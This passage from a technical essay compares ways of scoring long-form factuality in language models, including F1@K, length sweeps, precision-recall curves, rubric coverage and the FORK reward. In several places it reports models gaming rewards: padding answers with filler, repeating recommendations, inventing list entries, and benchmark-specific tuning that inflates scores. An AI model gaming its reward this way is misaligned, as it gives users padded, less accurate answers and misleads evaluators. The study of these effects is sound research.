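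Setting K by type of question does not remove this mismatch. Only a separate target for every question would remove it, and setting those targets would require estimating how many facts about each subject are worth telling.

### Deliberate tuning and drift

A developer could make all the changes described so far deliberately, by reading the benchmark's documentation, calculating the best length and writing an instruction for the test that ordinary users never receive. The same changes can also arise without anyone intending them, when training reinforces whatever habits raise the score.

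Drift can happen under GRPO, a common training method. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. Every token in an answer receives the same credit, as *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes in its study of answers based on retrieved documents. Suppose a model writes one answer like A's and one like B's, and the reward is F1@64. Training then makes B's answer more likely and A's less likely. It reinforces B's 16 unsupported claims along with the 64 supported ones, although nobody has told the model about the target or asked it to guess.

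A model's answers can start getting longer before anyone trains it for factuality. Huang and Chen tested the parts of their method separately, starting from the same version of Gemma 2B. Their general preference data consists of answers to varied prompts, with labels showing which answers a judge preferred.

| Training of Gemma 2B | F1@100 | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.7 | 77.4 |
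| One round on general preference data | 68.9 | 69.9 |
| The same, plus answers labelled by F1@100 | 73.1 | 73.3 |
| The same, plus sentences labelled by accuracy | 77.1 | 78.4 |
| Full method, three rounds | 86.5 | 79.6 |

Training on general preference data raised F1@100 by 7 points but lowered precision by more than 7. Huang and Chen note that both people and language models tend to prefer longer answers, so training on their preferences usually lengthens a model's output. Adding the F1@100 labels improved precision somewhat, but it returned to its starting level only when the training also used labels for individual sentences, where a sentence passed only if all its claims did. The last two rounds added 9 points to F1@100 and about 1 to precision.

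Asking for a set length can also bring answers much closer to the target than drift does. When Amatya and colleagues retrained the same small model with the method but without the general preference data, its answers ranged from 1 claim to 253, and F1@100 fell.

Whether training makes answers longer or shorter depends on the reward, and rewarding precision tends to make them shorter. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* guards against this in one of its training methods, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The method uses only pairs whose lengths differ by no more than 10 per cent, because otherwise the more accurate answer would usually be the shorter one and the model would learn to be brief. *Copying Is Not Grounding* reports that training on the share of supported sentences also leads to shortcuts. It therefore measures both error rates and the number of supported sentences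 that a model has written itself, which falls when the model merely writes less.

The two causes call for different precautions. Benchmark organizers can forbid special instructions and run every system with its ordinary settings, which would prevent the simplest deliberate tuning. That rule doesn't prevent drift, because behavior learned in training appears in every setting. Developers can look for drift by recording S and T separately during training. If F1@K rises while precision stays flat and T rises towards the target, the score is improving because the answers contain more claims, and someone has to read them to find out whether the additional claims are worth having.

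## The case for reporting precision and recall at several lengths

F1@K combines two counts into one number, so answers of different quality can tie. With a target K of 64, an answer with 56 supported claims out of 64 and an answer with 63 out of 80 both score 0.875. The first contains 8 unsupported claims and the second contains 17.

The longer answer has 16 extra claims, of which 7 are supported and 9 are not. Extra claims leave the F1@64 score unchanged when the share supported is half the score, and here that share is 44 per cent, half of 0.875. The seven extra supported claims therefore offset the nine unsupported ones. Someone writing an obituary would probably not accept that trade-off, though someone writing a pub quiz might.

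### Reporting precision and the count separately

The simplest remedy is to publish precision and the number of supported claims side by side and let readers weigh them. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* does this and raises two objections to K. The first, that recall can exceed 1, does not apply to the capped version that Luo and colleagues and others use. The second, that a median number of claims is a poor estimate of how many facts a complete answer would need, applies with or without a cap.

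The same paper's results for four models show what the separate numbers add. QwQ and DeepSeek R1 are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, and each is listed below an ordinary model from the same developer. Precision and supported claims are averages over six benchmarks, and the last column is a rough F1 calculated from those averages.

| Model | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Rough F1@32 |
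|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4 | 21.9 | 0.59 |
| QwQ 32B | 38.3 | 27.3 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.0 | 30.7 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44.7 | 27.0 | 0.58 |

F1 is lower for both reasoning models, but only the other two columns show that their problems differ. QwQ gave more supported facts than Qwen 2.5 but also many more errors, while DeepSeek R1 gave fewer supported facts than V3 and was less accurate.

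Precision and recall measured once describe each model at only one length. QwQ wrote about 71 claims per answer and Qwen 2.5 about 43. QwQ may know less, or Qwen 2.5 might make just as many errors if it wrote 71 claims. The way to find out is to have Qwen 2.5 write longer answers.

### Drawing the curve

A length sweep does this for every system in the comparison:

1. Choose a set of questions and several lengths, such as 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words.
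2. Put every question to the system once at each length, changing nothing but the length instruction.
3. Extract and check the claims as usual, and record S and T for each answer.
4. For each length, average the precision and the number of supported claims over all questions.
5. Plot average precision against average supported claims and join the points.

If one system's line lies above another's, that system gives the same number of supported claims with fewer errors. The horizontal axis could show recall at K instead of a count of supported claims, but that would require choosing K, and all points beyond that target would sit at 1.

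Evaluators must count the words the system actually wrote, because requested and actual lengths can differ widely. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) tested eight models on 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. It used word limits of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000, as well as no limit. Under the 1,000-word limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 881 words and Grok 4 averaged 280.

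Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan measured coverage, the share of a prepared list of arguments that an answer asserts, rather than factual accuracy. Claude's coverage was 8.7 points higher than Grok's at the 1,000-word limit. When they grouped answers by actual length, they found much smaller differences between models, so they attribute the gap mainly to length. That may overstate the effect of length for Claude and Grok, since Claude still led by 6.5 points among answers of 300 to 500 words.

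Adjusting for length can reverse a comparison. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found that concise answers seemed more faithful to retrieved documents than verbose ones, but that the verbose answers were more faithful after the adjustment.

A sweep could also request a number of facts instead of words, but a system may invent entries to reach the number. *Padding to k* (2026) reports this effect when open-weight models have to extract a minimum number of items from a text. For the model Kimi K3, the share of lists with surplus entries rose from 14 to 78 per cent after a repeated request to meet the minimum. An upper limit is safer, because a system that has run out of facts can stop.

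A sweep tests the system by making it write new answers. Rescoring one set of answers with several values of K tests the metric instead, because S and T stay the same and only the formula changes.

### The tied systems at other lengths

Suppose the two tied answers are typical of two systems, D and E, and a tester also asks both systems for shorter and longer answers. The figures for the shorter and longer answers are invented.

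| Request | System | Claims | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | D | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.452 |
| Short | E | 24 | 19 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.432 |
| Medium | D | 64 | 56 | 8 | 0.88 | 0.875 |
| Medium | E | 80 | 63 | 17 | 0.79 | 0.875 |
| Long | D | 120 | 96 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.889 |
| Long | E | 160 | 96 | 64 | 0.60 | 0.750 |

D is better than E at every length. When asked for a short answer, both systems give 19 supported claims, but E makes five errors and D makes one. When asked for a long answer, both give 96 supported claims, with 64 errors from E and 24 from D. At medium length they tie only because D stops earlier. Linear interpolation between D's medium and long results suggests that D would make about 11 errors in giving 63 supported claims, compared with E's 17.

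Other invented figures would reverse the result. If E's long answers had 128 supported claims out of 160 and D's had 72 out of 120, E would be the better choice for anyone who wants a lot of detail, even though the scores at medium length would still tie.

An F1@64 score depends both on how accurate a system is at each length and on which length it chooses. A curve showing precision and recall at several lengths separates the two, which removes much of the reward for choosing the right length. System A in the previous section raised its F1@64 by adding 18 guesses, half of them right. On a curve, those guesses only move A from 38 supported claims at a precision of 0.95 to 47 at 0.81. Whether that is a good result depends on the precision of other systems at 47 supported claims.

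### Signs of tuning

A system tuned to one target may score well there and badly at other lengths. E has this pattern, since it ties with D at the target and loses on both sides. But E might show the same pattern without any tuning, because it has learned fewer facts than D. A better test compares a system with its own earlier version. If training made the system more accurate in general, its scores should rise at every length. If they rise only near K, it has probably learned to write one kind of answer.

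The other sign is an answer length that barely changes with the length requested. If a system writes 75 claims when asked for a short answer and 85 when asked for a long one, its results cluster near the target instead of forming a curve. Some rigidity is normal, so the tester needs a baseline. Grok 4 was the least responsive of the eight models that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan tested at the longer limits, yet its answers still grew from 36 words under the lowest limit to 280 under the highest, so a system that stayed near 80 claims at every requested length would stand out.

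Neither sign would appear if a developer trained a system at every length in the sweep. Testers can make such training harder by choosing the lengths at random and not announcing them. If a system still does well at all of them, it does much of what users want, provided its claims are useful.

### A sweep of GPT-4o

The precision figures quoted earlier for different lengths come from *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, which carried out most of these steps with GPT-4o. The researchers asked for biographies of 183 people, some famous and some obscure, and for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They requested about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words and changed nothing else. The model always chose its most likely next token, so differences between lengths did not come from random sampling.

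To check the claims, the researchers built a tool that compares each one with a Wikipedia page and searches Google only for claims the page does not support. On 786 claims from biographies, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 89 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for SAFE and 70 per cent for FActScore.

The biographies' precision fell from 94.5 to 90.5 per cent, and more than half of that fall came between 100 and 200 words. The descriptions' precision fell by only 1.2 points over the whole range of lengths.

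The published plots show precision against words, so they show how precision falls as answers get longer but not how many more supported claims those answers contain. At the rate of 12 claims per 100 words assumed in the previous section, a 100-word biography would contain roughly 11 supported claims and 0.7 errors, and a 500-word one about 54 supported claims and 5.7 errors. The longer biography would have nearly five times as many supported claims and more than eight times as many errors.

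The researchers then tested three explanations for the fall. The first was that early errors cause later ones, but when they planted an error in the opening sentence, it had almost no effect on the rest.

The second explanation was that a model becomes less accurate as the text it has already written grows. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o write about a person's early life at various lengths, then write 200 words on the person's career, and scored only the career part. The precision of that part fell only slightly, from 92.5 per cent after about 100 words to 92.3 after about 400. When the opening topic was personal life, it rose slightly, from 92.5 to 92.8.

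The remaining explanation was that the model runs out of facts it knows reliably. The researchers tested this with the one-topic and two-topic biographies described in the previous section. Splitting the text between two topics raised precision by two to three points for all three pairs of topics, and the researchers conclude that running out of reliable knowledge is the main cause.

The evidence for exhaustion is indirect, since nobody could inspect what GPT-4o knew, and other studies point to additional causes. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) asked models for several specific facts in one prompt, and accuracy fell from 51.3 per cent for the first fact to 30.1 per cent for the fifth. The models generally did better when each question came separately, so lack of knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. Errors also tended to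 follow earlier errors in the same answer. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) studied models that describe images and proposes context, not length itself, as the underlying cause.

For a benchmark, the fall in precision matters more than its cause, but the cause affects how to draw the curve. If precision falls because facts run out, it will fall sooner for an obscure judge than for a famous actor. Averaging the two would hide that precision drops steeply for the judge and barely for the actor, so separate curves for well-known and little-known subjects would be more informative.

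The sweep covers one model from 2024, and the researchers warn that controlling length by instruction may not work with weaker models. They also call for measures that combine precision with coverage, but their plots don't combine the two.

### Cutting one answer at several points

There is a cheaper way to get a curve, which needs only one long answer per question. The system gives each claim in the answer a confidence value. The tester sorts the claims from most to least confident, cuts the list at successive points and scores what remains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer has 40 claims:

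| Claims kept | Supported | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 most confident | 10 | 1.00 |
| 20 most confident | 19 | 0.95 |
| 30 most confident | 27 | 0.90 |
| All 40 | 34 | 0.85 |

The checker labels each claim once, and all four points on the curve use the same labels. But the curve cannot extend beyond the length of the original answer, and a list of the remaining claims is not the text a user would have received by asking for a shorter answer.

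In a length sweep, a flat line means that the system stays accurate as it writes more. When a tester instead cuts claims from a list by confidence, a flat line may only mean that the confidence values are useless, since deleting claims at random leaves precision about the same.

A model's confidence can be a poor guide to which of its claims are correct. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect claims, using the chance that a correct claim has higher confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Llama 3.1 8B, confidence based on the probabilities of the model's own words scored 0.54 on general factual questions and 0.69 on biographies. Training raised the first figure to 0.67 and left the second almost unchanged, at 0.68.

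Liu and Wang use these values to plot accuracy against recall. Their model lists its claims with a confidence level for each, drops those below a threshold and writes the answer from the rest. Raising the threshold requires no retraining and makes the answers more accurate but less complete.

A second setting, the penalty per claim used in training, determines which curve the model gets. A correct claim adds 1 minus the penalty to the reward, and an incorrect one subtracts the penalty. With a penalty of 0.6, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim has a better than 60 per cent chance of being correct. This threshold is the same however many claims the answer has, so the reward sets no target number of facts. A penalty of 0.6 gave the best curve overall, while a penalty of 1.0, which gives no reward for correct claims, made the model too cautious.

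One weakness of the plot is that each point combines results from different questions. Accuracy comes from three benchmarks and recall from a fourth, which supplies lists of expected claims.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) has curves for five models, including GPT-5.2, that plot the share of claims that are wrong against the share of the original information that remains. The methods compared include cutting uncertain claims and the paper's own method, which replaces them with vaguer ones. For example, a model that is unsure of the day someone was born would give only the year.

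The area under each curve summarises it, with a smaller area meaning fewer errors across the range. For GPT-5.2's biographies, the area was 11.6 when the method deleted uncertain claims and 7.5 when it made them vaguer. The original answers were the same in both cases, so a single score for them could not have shown this difference.

A developer can also use such a curve to choose a setting. Goren and colleagues set aside some prompts to find the confidence threshold that meets a chosen error rate, then apply it to new answers. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related method that varies the threshold with the prompt. The developer then sets the target by choosing an acceptable error rate, which is easier to explain to a user than a K of 64.

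### Asking for accuracy instead of length

Asking a model directly for answers that are 80, 90 or 100 per cent reliable may not be a good way to trace the curve. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Factuality on Demand*, using biographies written by Mistral 7B, a small open model. Without such an instruction, 5.5 per cent of its answers had a precision of at least 90 per cent. When it was told to include only information it was 90 per cent confident of, 3.8 per cent of its answers did.

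Gong and colleagues then removed the least confident claims from the model's own biographies until the rest met the requested level, and trained the model on the edited versions. After training, 12.6 per cent of answers met the 90 per cent level. When the request was for complete accuracy, 23.6 per cent had no errors, compared with none before.

The published curves show the model before and after training, but their informativeness axis counts all claims, including false ones. Adding false claims therefore makes an answer count as more informative, although its precision drops. It would be better to count only supported claims.

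Goren and colleagues also put confidence thresholds into prompts and found no meaningful trade-off between errors and detail. For models without special training, requesting a length is a more dependable way to get different combinations of precision and recall.

### What a sweep costs

Each extra length requires writing and checking another set of answers. Goren and colleagues judged it infeasible to write separate answers for each confidence threshold at the scale of their study. They compared methods that produce only one point with their own curve at the same amount of retained information, which is a sensible compromise when only some systems have a curve.

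Testing a few lengths is still affordable. The GPT-4o sweep had 1,615 answers, from 323 prompts at five lengths. At the cost per answer that the researchers report, scoring them all would cost about $108 with their checker and nearly $800 with SAFE. Checking the answers one at a time would take about eight days. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes a parallel version of VeriScore that takes under five seconds per answer, or a little over two hours for the whole sweep, but it runs on 32 high-end graphics processors.

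If the cost of checking is proportional to the number of words, testing only at 100, 300 and 500 words would save 40 per cent. Three lengths are enough to identify a system that does well at one length and badly at the others, but too few to show where performance drops suddenly.

### When curves cross

If one system is more accurate in short answers and another in long ones, their curves of accuracy against length cross, and neither system is better overall. Reporting results at several lengths therefore may not produce the single ranking that a leaderboard needs.

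Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, for example, publish coverage results for five ranges of actual length, up to 700 words, in which at least seven of the eight models have answers. A different model leads in each range: Kimi K3 up to 100 words, then Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The margins are all under two points, so some of the changes may be chance, but a test at only one of these lengths would still have ranked one model first.

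The area under the curve would restore a single ranking of systems, but someone has to choose the range of lengths. Including very long answers favours systems that know a great deal, and stopping at 100 words favours careful ones. Goren and colleagues calculate areas only over the range that both methods cover, which keeps each comparison fair but means the range differs between comparisons. The range plays the same role as K, though a poor choice does less damage because the area averages over many lengths.

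Where the lines clearly cross, readers can use the crossing point to choose a system. Someone who wants ten facts should use a different system from someone who wants sixty.

### Systems that ignore the requested length

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on requested lengths from 16 to 8,192 words. When asked to match a length exactly, 23 of the models scored below 60 out of 100. GPT-4o missed the requested length by 31 per cent on average. But most models followed requests for short answers reasonably well, and the averages include requests for thousands of words, far longer than the answers in a typical factuality benchmark.

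Systems don't have to match the requested lengths exactly for a sweep to work. The horizontal axis shows the number of claims a system wrote, so a 420-word answer to a request for 500 words is still a valid point. The points only have to be far enough apart to form a curve, as they are in Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's data, where GPT-4o averaged 92 words under a limit of 100, 185 under 200 and 504 under 1,000.

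If a system's longest answers contain 40 supported claims, its line ends there, and a fair comparison with other systems has to stop at 40 too. The tester should report where each line ends, because someone who needs 80 facts can't use a system that never gives more than 40.

### Filler raises the whole line

Reporting precision and recall at several lengths offers little protection against filler. Suppose D adds 20 supported filler claims to every answer, without adding useful facts or removing errors. Its short answers now have 39 supported claims out of 40, its medium ones 76 out of 84 and its long ones 116 out of 140. Precision and the number of supported claims both rise at every length. At 56 supported claims, D's precision was 0.875, and on the new line it is about 0.93.

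A flat line might be a sign of filler, since general statements don't run out the way facts about a person do. But a system that knows its subject well can also produce a flat line, which may be why GPT-4o's line for descriptions is nearly flat.

The horizontal axis that Goren and colleagues use leaves out some filler because they weight each claim by how far it narrows down the possibilities. "Born in London" counts for more than "born in England", and "is a person" counts for nothing. However, an off-topic fact can still earn full weight if it is specific enough.

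## The case for marking answers against a list of expected facts

F1@K and precision-recall curves both give credit for any claim that the checker marks as supported, so filler raises both. The alternative is to list in advance the facts a good answer needs and count only those towards recall. Explaining a tax form might take five facts and explaining a war forty, so no single number works as a target for every question.

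A question's reference fact set is the list of facts expected in its answer. *LongRecall* (2025) defines recall as the share of those facts that the answer's claims cover, alone or in combination. Each fact counts once, so repeating it in other words does not raise recall.

Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, 15 of them supported, and covers 6 of the 10 facts on its list of expected facts. The table compares two ways of extending the answer.

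| Change to the answer | F1@32 | F1 with the ten-fact list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Add 20 true filler claims | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Add 2 of the missing facts | 0.63 | 0.79 |

Under F1@32, filler is by far the better choice. When the answer is marked against the list, filler helps only by raising precision, and it could never bring the score above 0.75.

*VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an answer that is accurate but uninformative. Asked why English was not the official language of the United States, Llama 3.1 70B said that no federal rule made it official, and every claim in its answer passed the check. But the answer covered only 34 per cent of the reference facts, because it gave none of the reasons, such as concern about discrimination.

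A list of expected facts also shows a developer which ones are missing from an answer. In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) criticize recall at K for, among other faults, not providing this information.

### Building and weighting the list

People have marked answers this way since 2003, when assessors at the US standards agency NIST began listing facts for questions in TREC, its evaluations of search and question-answering systems. Writing the lists is slow. It took assessors about two and a half hours per question for TREC in 2024, according to *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025).

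*Beyond Precision* automates the process in four steps:

1. Retrieve documents for the question, for example from Wikipedia for biographies and from Google Search for LongFact.
2. Extract short factual statements from the documents, using VeriScore's method, and merge near-duplicates.
3. Have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps to answer the question) and for salience (how central it is to the topic).
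4. Rank the facts by importance and keep the highest, either up to a fixed number or above a threshold.

With r for the relevance rating and s for the salience rating, the formulas are:

- Importance: α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4, where α and β set how much each rating matters
- Weighted recall: the total importance of the covered facts, divided by the total importance of all the listed facts

Weighting facts by importance deals with the earlier problem in the biography of Mary I, where a fact about a favourite dress could replace how she regained her place in the succession. In an invented example with α and β both 1, her becoming queen has an importance of 2, her return to the succession 1.75 and the dress 0.25. Without weights, a biography that omits any one of these three facts has a recall of 0.67. With weights, omitting the dress gives a recall of 0.94, and omitting her return to the succession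 gives 0.56.

A language model decides whether the answer covers each fact. It is instructed to count a fact only if a careful reader, relying only on the answer's claims, would be confident that the fact is true.

*MAD-Fact* (2025) applies importance weights to both precision and recall, so a trivial true claim should add little to either. Its recall formula also includes a factor to allow for the gap between the list of expected facts and a perfect answer.

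### What six models covered

*Beyond Precision* tests six models on 183 biographies, 200 LongFact questions and 200 prompts from LongForm, a dataset of writing tasks that a language model generated from existing documents. The main results give every listed fact equal weight. For LongFact, where the lists average 7.4 facts, they are:

| Model | Claims per listed fact | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
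|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | 35.9 | 30.3 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 34.4 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.3 | 36.5 | 34.7 | 30.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.6 | 35.5 | 37.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2 | 38.6 | 42.6 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8.1 | 28.6 | 44.4 | 30.4 |

(The paper's text gives 44.4 as GPT-4o-mini's F1, but in its table that figure is Gemini's recall.)

Gemini made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini about 38, but Gemini's recall was only 1.8 points higher, or roughly an eighth of one listed fact, and its precision was 10 points lower. Counting supported claims would still have ranked Gemini first, with about 17 per answer to GPT-4o-mini's 15.

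Writing more did not reliably help the other models either. Qwen made slightly more claims per listed fact than GPT-4o-mini, but its recall was 8 points lower. On LongForm, GPT-4o-mini made the fewest claims per listed fact (1.4) and had the highest precision.

The scores for biographies are suspiciously low, with precision between 6.3 and 14.1 per cent and recall between 3.0 and 10.9. GPT-4o-mini's precision was 13.3 per cent, whereas more than 90 per cent of the claims in GPT-4o's biographies passed in the length study described earlier. The retrieved passages probably covered too little of each person's life, since GPT-4o's larger size can hardly explain the gap. Thin coverage would also explain why most of the failed claims were unsupported by the evidence rather than contradicted by it.

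The low recall may come partly from the extraction prompt, which calls for new or unusual facts and discourages general statements. In the prompt's example, a passage about the actor Adam Brody yields his date of birth, his breakthrough role and two items about awards. The list omits that he is an American actor, so a biography would get no credit for mentioning it.

The researchers also compared lists built from relevance alone, salience alone and both together. They conclude that models cover a few very important facts better than they cover the full list. They prefer the combined rating partly because it gave the most robust recall, but a list on which models score well isn't necessarily a better list. To show that it is better, people would need to judge whether the right facts were chosen.

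### When coverage is the whole reward

A list gives the least protection when the score includes no precision term, and many developers train models on such scores. They use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria, such as "states that allergies can cause coughing", written for one question. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns.

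In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on medical questions with this reward and used three much stronger models to compare its answers with those of the starting model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they applied the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent when they judged overall quality without them.

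The judges also rated the answers on seven-point scales. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Average length grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

Some of the damage in such training comes from graders that give credit too easily. In runs with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three judges rejected rose from 39 per cent early in training to 65 per cent. Often the answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent, and overall quality still fell, but by less than half as much.

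Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics cause much of the remaining loss. They found that 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight is for things an answer should contain, and only 8.6 per cent is for avoiding errors or other faults. A rubric's writer can list what an answer should include, but not every way it could be wrong, bloated or off the point. The researchers call their evidence correlational and suggest changing the weights as a next step.

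In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) raised the weight of criteria about faults, using the same starting model and rubrics from the same collection. The answers hardly got shorter, averaging 9,106 characters instead of 9,195. The imbalance in weight therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless the new weights were still too small.

Answers of about 9,000 characters were probably close to the longest the model could write, because the training setup allowed only 2,000 tokens. In one published example, the model answers a question about allergies and coughing, signs off with "Stay well!", and then starts again. It recommends the same three antihistamines four times before breaking off mid-list. In a physics example, the model correctly calculates the work done as 2π, but then adds a verification step in which it claims that the force is conservative, which would make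 the answer zero.

### How FORK adds precision

Ryu and colleagues propose a reward called FORK, which combines rubric coverage with a stricter kind of precision. To count towards it, a piece of text must be both correct and necessary. The calculation works as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence each and discards greetings, headings and transitions.
2. The grader decides which criteria the answer meets and which units contribute to each.
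3. Each criterion has one credit, which the contributing units share equally. A unit's total is the sum of its shares from all criteria.
4. The grader sets a threshold for the answer. Units whose total reaches the threshold count as necessary.
5. The grader separately judges whether each unit is factually correct.
6. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct, and recall is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

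The reward is then an F-score, (1 + β²)PR/(β²P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. A β of 1 gives the ordinary F1, while a higher β puts more weight on recall. (This β is unrelated to the one in the importance formula.)

Suppose the rubric for the question about coughing has three equally weighted criteria: that allergies can cause coughs, that a suitable medicine exists, and when to see a doctor. An answer has seven true sentences, with one on the cause, four recommending the same antihistamine, one on when to see a doctor, and one on the history of antihistamines.

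Each of the four recommendations gets a quarter of a credit and the history gets none. With a threshold of 0.5, only two of the seven sentences count as necessary, so precision is 0.29 and F1 is 0.44. Deleting three of the recommendations gives the fourth a full credit and raises F1 to 0.86, and deleting the history as well raises it to 1. Under F1@K, deleting true sentences could never raise the score.

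Credit sharing has a drawback when a criterion asks for several items, such as three symptoms. An answer that gives each symptom its own sentence splits the credit three ways, and all three sentences may fall below the threshold. The grader can lower the threshold, but that could also let repetition through. Criteria that ask for several items carry about 18 per cent of the weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' analysis.

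### What FORK changed

The next table shows Ryu and colleagues' results on medical questions. A win means GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Reward used in training | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Wins (%) | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
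| Coverage, with general criteria against padding and errors | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 |
| Coverage, with new criteria at every step (OnlineRubrics) | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 8,736 |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

FORK's answers were 2.6 times shorter than those of the model trained on coverage alone, and their recall was about three points lower. With β at 1.25, recall was 35.8 per cent, about the same as that of the coverage-only model, and precision was 49.0 per cent.

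In their summary, Ryu and colleagues say the win rate rose from 10.6 to 68.0 per cent on these questions and from 22.1 to 74.1 per cent on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians (the next section covers its adjustment for length). They attribute the lower figures to the original coverage reward, but in the tables those figures belong to OnlineRubrics. The original coverage reward did worse, at 3.1 and 7.1 per cent.

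The general criteria against padding and errors made little difference, although they described almost exactly what FORK measures. A single yes-or-no criterion for the whole answer is only a small part of the reward, and once an answer has failed it, more padding doesn't lower the reward further, whereas FORK counts every unnecessary sentence. That may be why the criteria had so little effect, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

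Part of FORK's advantage in wins comes from the judge's instructions, which said that a long list with several errors should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. With a different prompt, FORK's win rate rose to 84.8 per cent, but that of one of its variants, which uses precision criteria written before training, rose from 20.7 per cent to 88.6. Win rates that change this much with the prompt are weak evidence about the size of any improvement, and there are no published results for the coverage-trained models under the second prompt.

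Training on overall preference won almost as often as FORK, so comparing answers with the starting model's answer also prevents most of the padding. FORK's clearer advantage is in recall, which was 5 points higher.

The FORK reward let the model cover more of what each question called for without the loss of accuracy that training on coverage caused, though it did not make the model more accurate than it was at the start. On the seven-point scale, factual correctness was 4.90 for the starting model, 3.77 after training on coverage and 4.81 after training with FORK. Completeness rose from 4.83 to 5.73.

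### What the lists leave out

The lists in *Beyond Precision* average 7.4 to 11.4 facts, depending on the dataset, so each fact is worth 9 to 14 points of recall. A typical biography makes far more claims than these lists contain.

Liu and colleagues built longer lists, averaging 64 to 71 facts, some from popular answers on Reddit and others from the answers of four language models. GPT-4o covered 77.1 per cent of the facts in the model-written lists and 16.5 per cent of those in the human-written ones. The first figure is inflated because GPT-4o was also used to produce the model-written lists. Mistral 123B was not, but its recall showed a similar gap, at 67.3 and 16.6 per cent. The two sets of lists also cover different questions, so the source of the lists may not explain the whole gap. Still, a recall figure means little unless readers know who wrote the list.

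Some questions have no natural list of expected facts. Liu and colleagues removed questions such as one asking for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo, because too many answers would be legitimate. To score answers to any question, Dejl and colleagues measure recall against a collection of texts that they assume contains everything important. The score therefore depends on the search that found the texts.

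The effect of an incomplete list depends on the score. In *Beyond Precision*, a true fact missing from the list adds nothing to recall but can still count towards precision if the retrieved documents support it. FORK is harsher because it counts a sentence that serves no criterion as unnecessary, which lowers precision as much as an error does. A medical answer could therefore lose marks for a useful warning that the rubric's writer had not thought of. Filters that judge usefulness without a list, discussed in a later section, would not have this particular problem.

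Checking the list before using it can fill some of the gaps. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) instructs a model to flag any draft criterion that names one item from a larger group or one step of a longer procedure, and then to search for the complete set.

### Lists and judges made by models

Automatic lists work better for ranking systems than for judging single answers. Pradeep and colleagues compared fully automatic scoring with human scoring on 56 questions from TREC 2024. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when unrelated. On their main measure, tau for the overall ranking of systems was 0.89 when people edited automatically drafted lists and 0.73 when they wrote the lists themselves. Average agreement was much lower for rankings on individual questions, between 0.36 and 0.54 across measures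 and types of list.

Scoring errors on individual questions partly cancel out when a leaderboard averages over many questions. They matter more in training, because a model can learn to exploit any error that recurs.

Automatic lists can also be too lenient. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) reports that lists from one system consistently gave higher scores than human-written lists did, which can make it harder to tell strong systems from the best ones.

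FORK also depends on judging whether a sentence is necessary, which is difficult for graders. When Ryu and colleagues asked their chosen grader directly, its verdicts had a correlation of only 0.53 with the majority verdict of three frontier models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness. Sharing credit worked better. In a test on 40 answers, the researchers deleted sentences that this method had labelled unnecessary, and recall barely fell until 40 per cent of the text was gone.

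### When a system knows the list

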